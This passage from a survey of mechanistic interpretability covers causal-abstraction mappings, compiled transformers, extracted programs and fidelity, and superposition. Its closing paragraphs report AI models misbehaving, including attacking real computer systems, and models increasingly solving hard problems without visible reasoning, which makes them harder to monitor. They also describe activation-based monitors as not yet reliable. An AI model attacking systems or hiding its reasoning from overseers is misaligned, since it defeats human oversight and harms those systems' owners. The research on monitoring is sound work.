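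Each input produces different activations in a layer, so the mapping can succeed by labelling those activations with the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, it can translate the new labels back into activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. The method with three comparisons then fits the network, but so does a method that compares only the first pair and does everything else in a single step, so a perfect match can't show which one the network uses.

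The theorem proves only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They trained a three-layer network on the two-pairs task, with each object given as a list of four numbers. When the mapping was a rotation, the match was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. When the mapping was a more flexible neural network, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and the difference between layers disappeared. The most flexible mappings got more than 80% of swaps right even on an untrained network with random weights.

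The same problem appears in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical text, Juana and Kristi find a mango in a bar, and the last sentence breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet the flexible mapping matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. Untrained models can't do the task, so the mapping must have supplied the algorithm.

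The mapping matched poorly when the test texts used names that weren't in its training data, a sign that it had learned some of the task itself. With rotations, the match in the largest model improved only as the model learned the task, which suggests that rotations depend more on what the model does. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. However, rotations may also learn some of the task, because they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

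This problem also arises outside artificial cases. When Grant and colleagues looked for counters in small recurrent networks, their more flexible method matched the networks to a one-counter program and a two-counter program equally well. Studies that copy a head's activations directly from one text to another, as Yang and colleagues did for the A-B-A pattern, avoid this particular risk because they don't train a mapping.

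### Which mappings to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep a permissive definition of implementing an algorithm. Any mapping that meets the condition lets researchers, at least in principle, control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such mapping explains the network. An explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs, and a mapping that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to do so.

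This is a reason to prefer rotations and other linear mappings, because a later layer can easily read a variable that lies along a straight direction, but it doesn't rule out non-linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence using vectors whose direction gives the symbol and whose size gives its position. They knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear mapping, but a method limited to linear mappings would miss one if it existed. The dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title remains, because loosening the limits on mappings to avoid missing a real variable also makes it possible to find one that isn't there.

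Papers from 2026 address the related question of where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't determine these locations, and adds the requirement that each variable have its own separate block of the network's variables. Even then, there may be more than one way to choose the blocks, because several mappings can connect the same network to the same algorithm (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026).

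Networks that behave identically can also differ inside. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report parity, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. It then looked for the smallest set of units that could carry the parity from one input to another in at least 90% of swaps. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. In one network, the number fell from four to three between two points in training, although accuracy rose only from 63 of 64 sequences to all 64. The number fell because a set of three units had crossed the 90% threshold, so the measured size of a circuit depends partly on the threshold.

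### Networks built from a known program

One way to test whether a method finds variables that aren't there is to try it on a network whose program is already known. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such networks. It introduces a programming language in which a program is a production system, a set of rules that each perform an action when a condition holds. Compilers turn the program into a transformer that carries it out exactly. Because every part of the transformer comes from the program, nobody has to infer what it does.

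Researchers could run distributed alignment search on a compiled transformer, compare the variables it finds with those in the source code, and test whether it rejects a different program that gives the same answers. If the method accepts both programs, a match on an ordinary network is weak evidence of how that network computes its answers. McCoy and colleagues used the same idea on a smaller scale when they tested DISCOVER on two artificial networks, one with systematic binding and one without.

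Smolensky and colleagues' language can express any computation a computer can perform. This answers the old objection that neural networks can't process abstract symbols, but it shows only that suitable weights exist. Training has to find those weights, and may instead find others that fit the data. Wu and colleagues' transformer, for example, could have learned only to follow chains of assignments, but it also kept a shortcut for answers on the first line. Smolensky and colleagues state that their work concerns what transformers can compute, not what they can learn.

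A method that works on a compiled network may fail on a trained one. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks in which every weight has a known function, and warns that training can leave the units of an equivalent network reordered, rescaled and entangled. Reordering is the least of these problems, because a method that tests units by their effects doesn't depend on their order. Entanglement is harder to handle, because one unit may contribute to several variables.

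Hand-built networks can also be fragile. One in the library stores a stack of symbols in the digits of a single number. Each time it removes a symbol, any error in the number grows 40-fold, so the network becomes unreliable after about eight removals. A proof that such a network can compute anything assumes perfectly precise numbers, which no real network has.

### Extracting a program and checking it

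Researchers can also extract rules or a program from a trained network. A solver or proof checker can then examine the program, whereas it could hardly examine billions of weights. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the program gives the same output as the network, including inputs where the network is wrong.

Some extracted descriptions cover only a small range of inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reviews LIME, a widely used method that slightly varies one input and fits a simple linear formula to the model's responses. The formula therefore applies only near that input. By contrast, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula for how Gemma retrieves a word from a list covers the whole task, and its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities.

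Even when a program has high fidelity to a network, a proof about the program may not hold for the network. Suppose the program extracted from the small network is the method with three comparisons. Its fidelity is measured on inputs in which each pair matches half the time and otherwise consists of two random numbers between 0 and 1. By calculation, the program and the network agree on 99.8% of these inputs. They disagree on about one in 600, when neither pair matches and one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's. A test on 1,000 such inputs would have nearly a one in five chance of missing every disagreement.

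A checker can prove that the program always answers yes when neither pair matches, but the network does not always do so, as (0, 1) and (0, 0.001) show. The proof is valid, but it covers only the program. Similarly, a logic solver given an unfaithful translation can reason correctly and still reach a conclusion that is false for the original problem.

To extend the guarantee to the network, someone has to prove that the network and the program agree on every input that matters. For the small network, this takes a line of algebra. If d₁ is the larger difference, the score is above 0 only when

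d₁ − d₂ > 0.99d₁ + 0.99d₂, which means d₁ > 199d₂.

If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 100, no nonzero difference can be more than 100 times another. The network therefore agrees with the program on all of these inputs, and the checker's proof applies to both. A language model has billions of weights and no such simple formula, so the same kind of proof would be far harder.

More testing can't replace this step. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that a network's result is fixed once the input and the intervention are fixed, and that chance enters only when researchers sample them. So a fidelity figure is an average over the inputs and interventions the researchers chose. Even a very precise average can miss a rare input that matters, and someone trying to make the network fail would look for that input.

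The gap between the description and the network no longer matters if the extracted program replaces the network. The automata in Sadhu and colleagues' router, for example, were built partly from Phi-4-mini's answers but sorted the questions without the model. Checking the automata therefore meant checking the program that made the decisions, even if Phi-4-mini would have sorted some questions differently.

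### Where practice stands

Many researchers in this area hope to read a network as one reads a computer program. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that one obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. Even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them would be hard to read, because some large weights join features that are never active together. These weights look like part of the program but do nothing useful.

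Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire disagrees about how serious this is. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change to its size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports that neurons in language models can be described concisely and have predictable activity.

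If this holds up, it would remove a major obstacle, and researchers would have less need for learned mappings of the kind Sutter and colleagues criticize. But describing each neuron well isn't enough to describe the algorithm. When Nikankin and colleagues labelled neurons one at a time, the neurons looked like a bag of heuristics for arithmetic. Only a study of how such neurons act as a group showed that they add systematically.

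Two leading interpretability teams have stopped making complete explanations their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly tried to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into parts and describing how they interact. The team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

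Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Anthropic needs to find out why its models sometimes misbehave, including when they attacked real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also expects a model's written reasoning to become a less complete guide to this, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the same trend, with models increasingly solving hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with problems that would take about 6 minutes for earlier models.

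Complete explanations have proved difficult, but Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's activations into ordinary text. It already uses these tools in monitors, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider the monitors reliable enough to be the main defence. A monitor can be useful without a full account of the network, because it only has to detect certain kinds of behaviour. But it has to detect them in situations that its developers didn't test, so it must generalize in a way that Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping didn't when the names changed.
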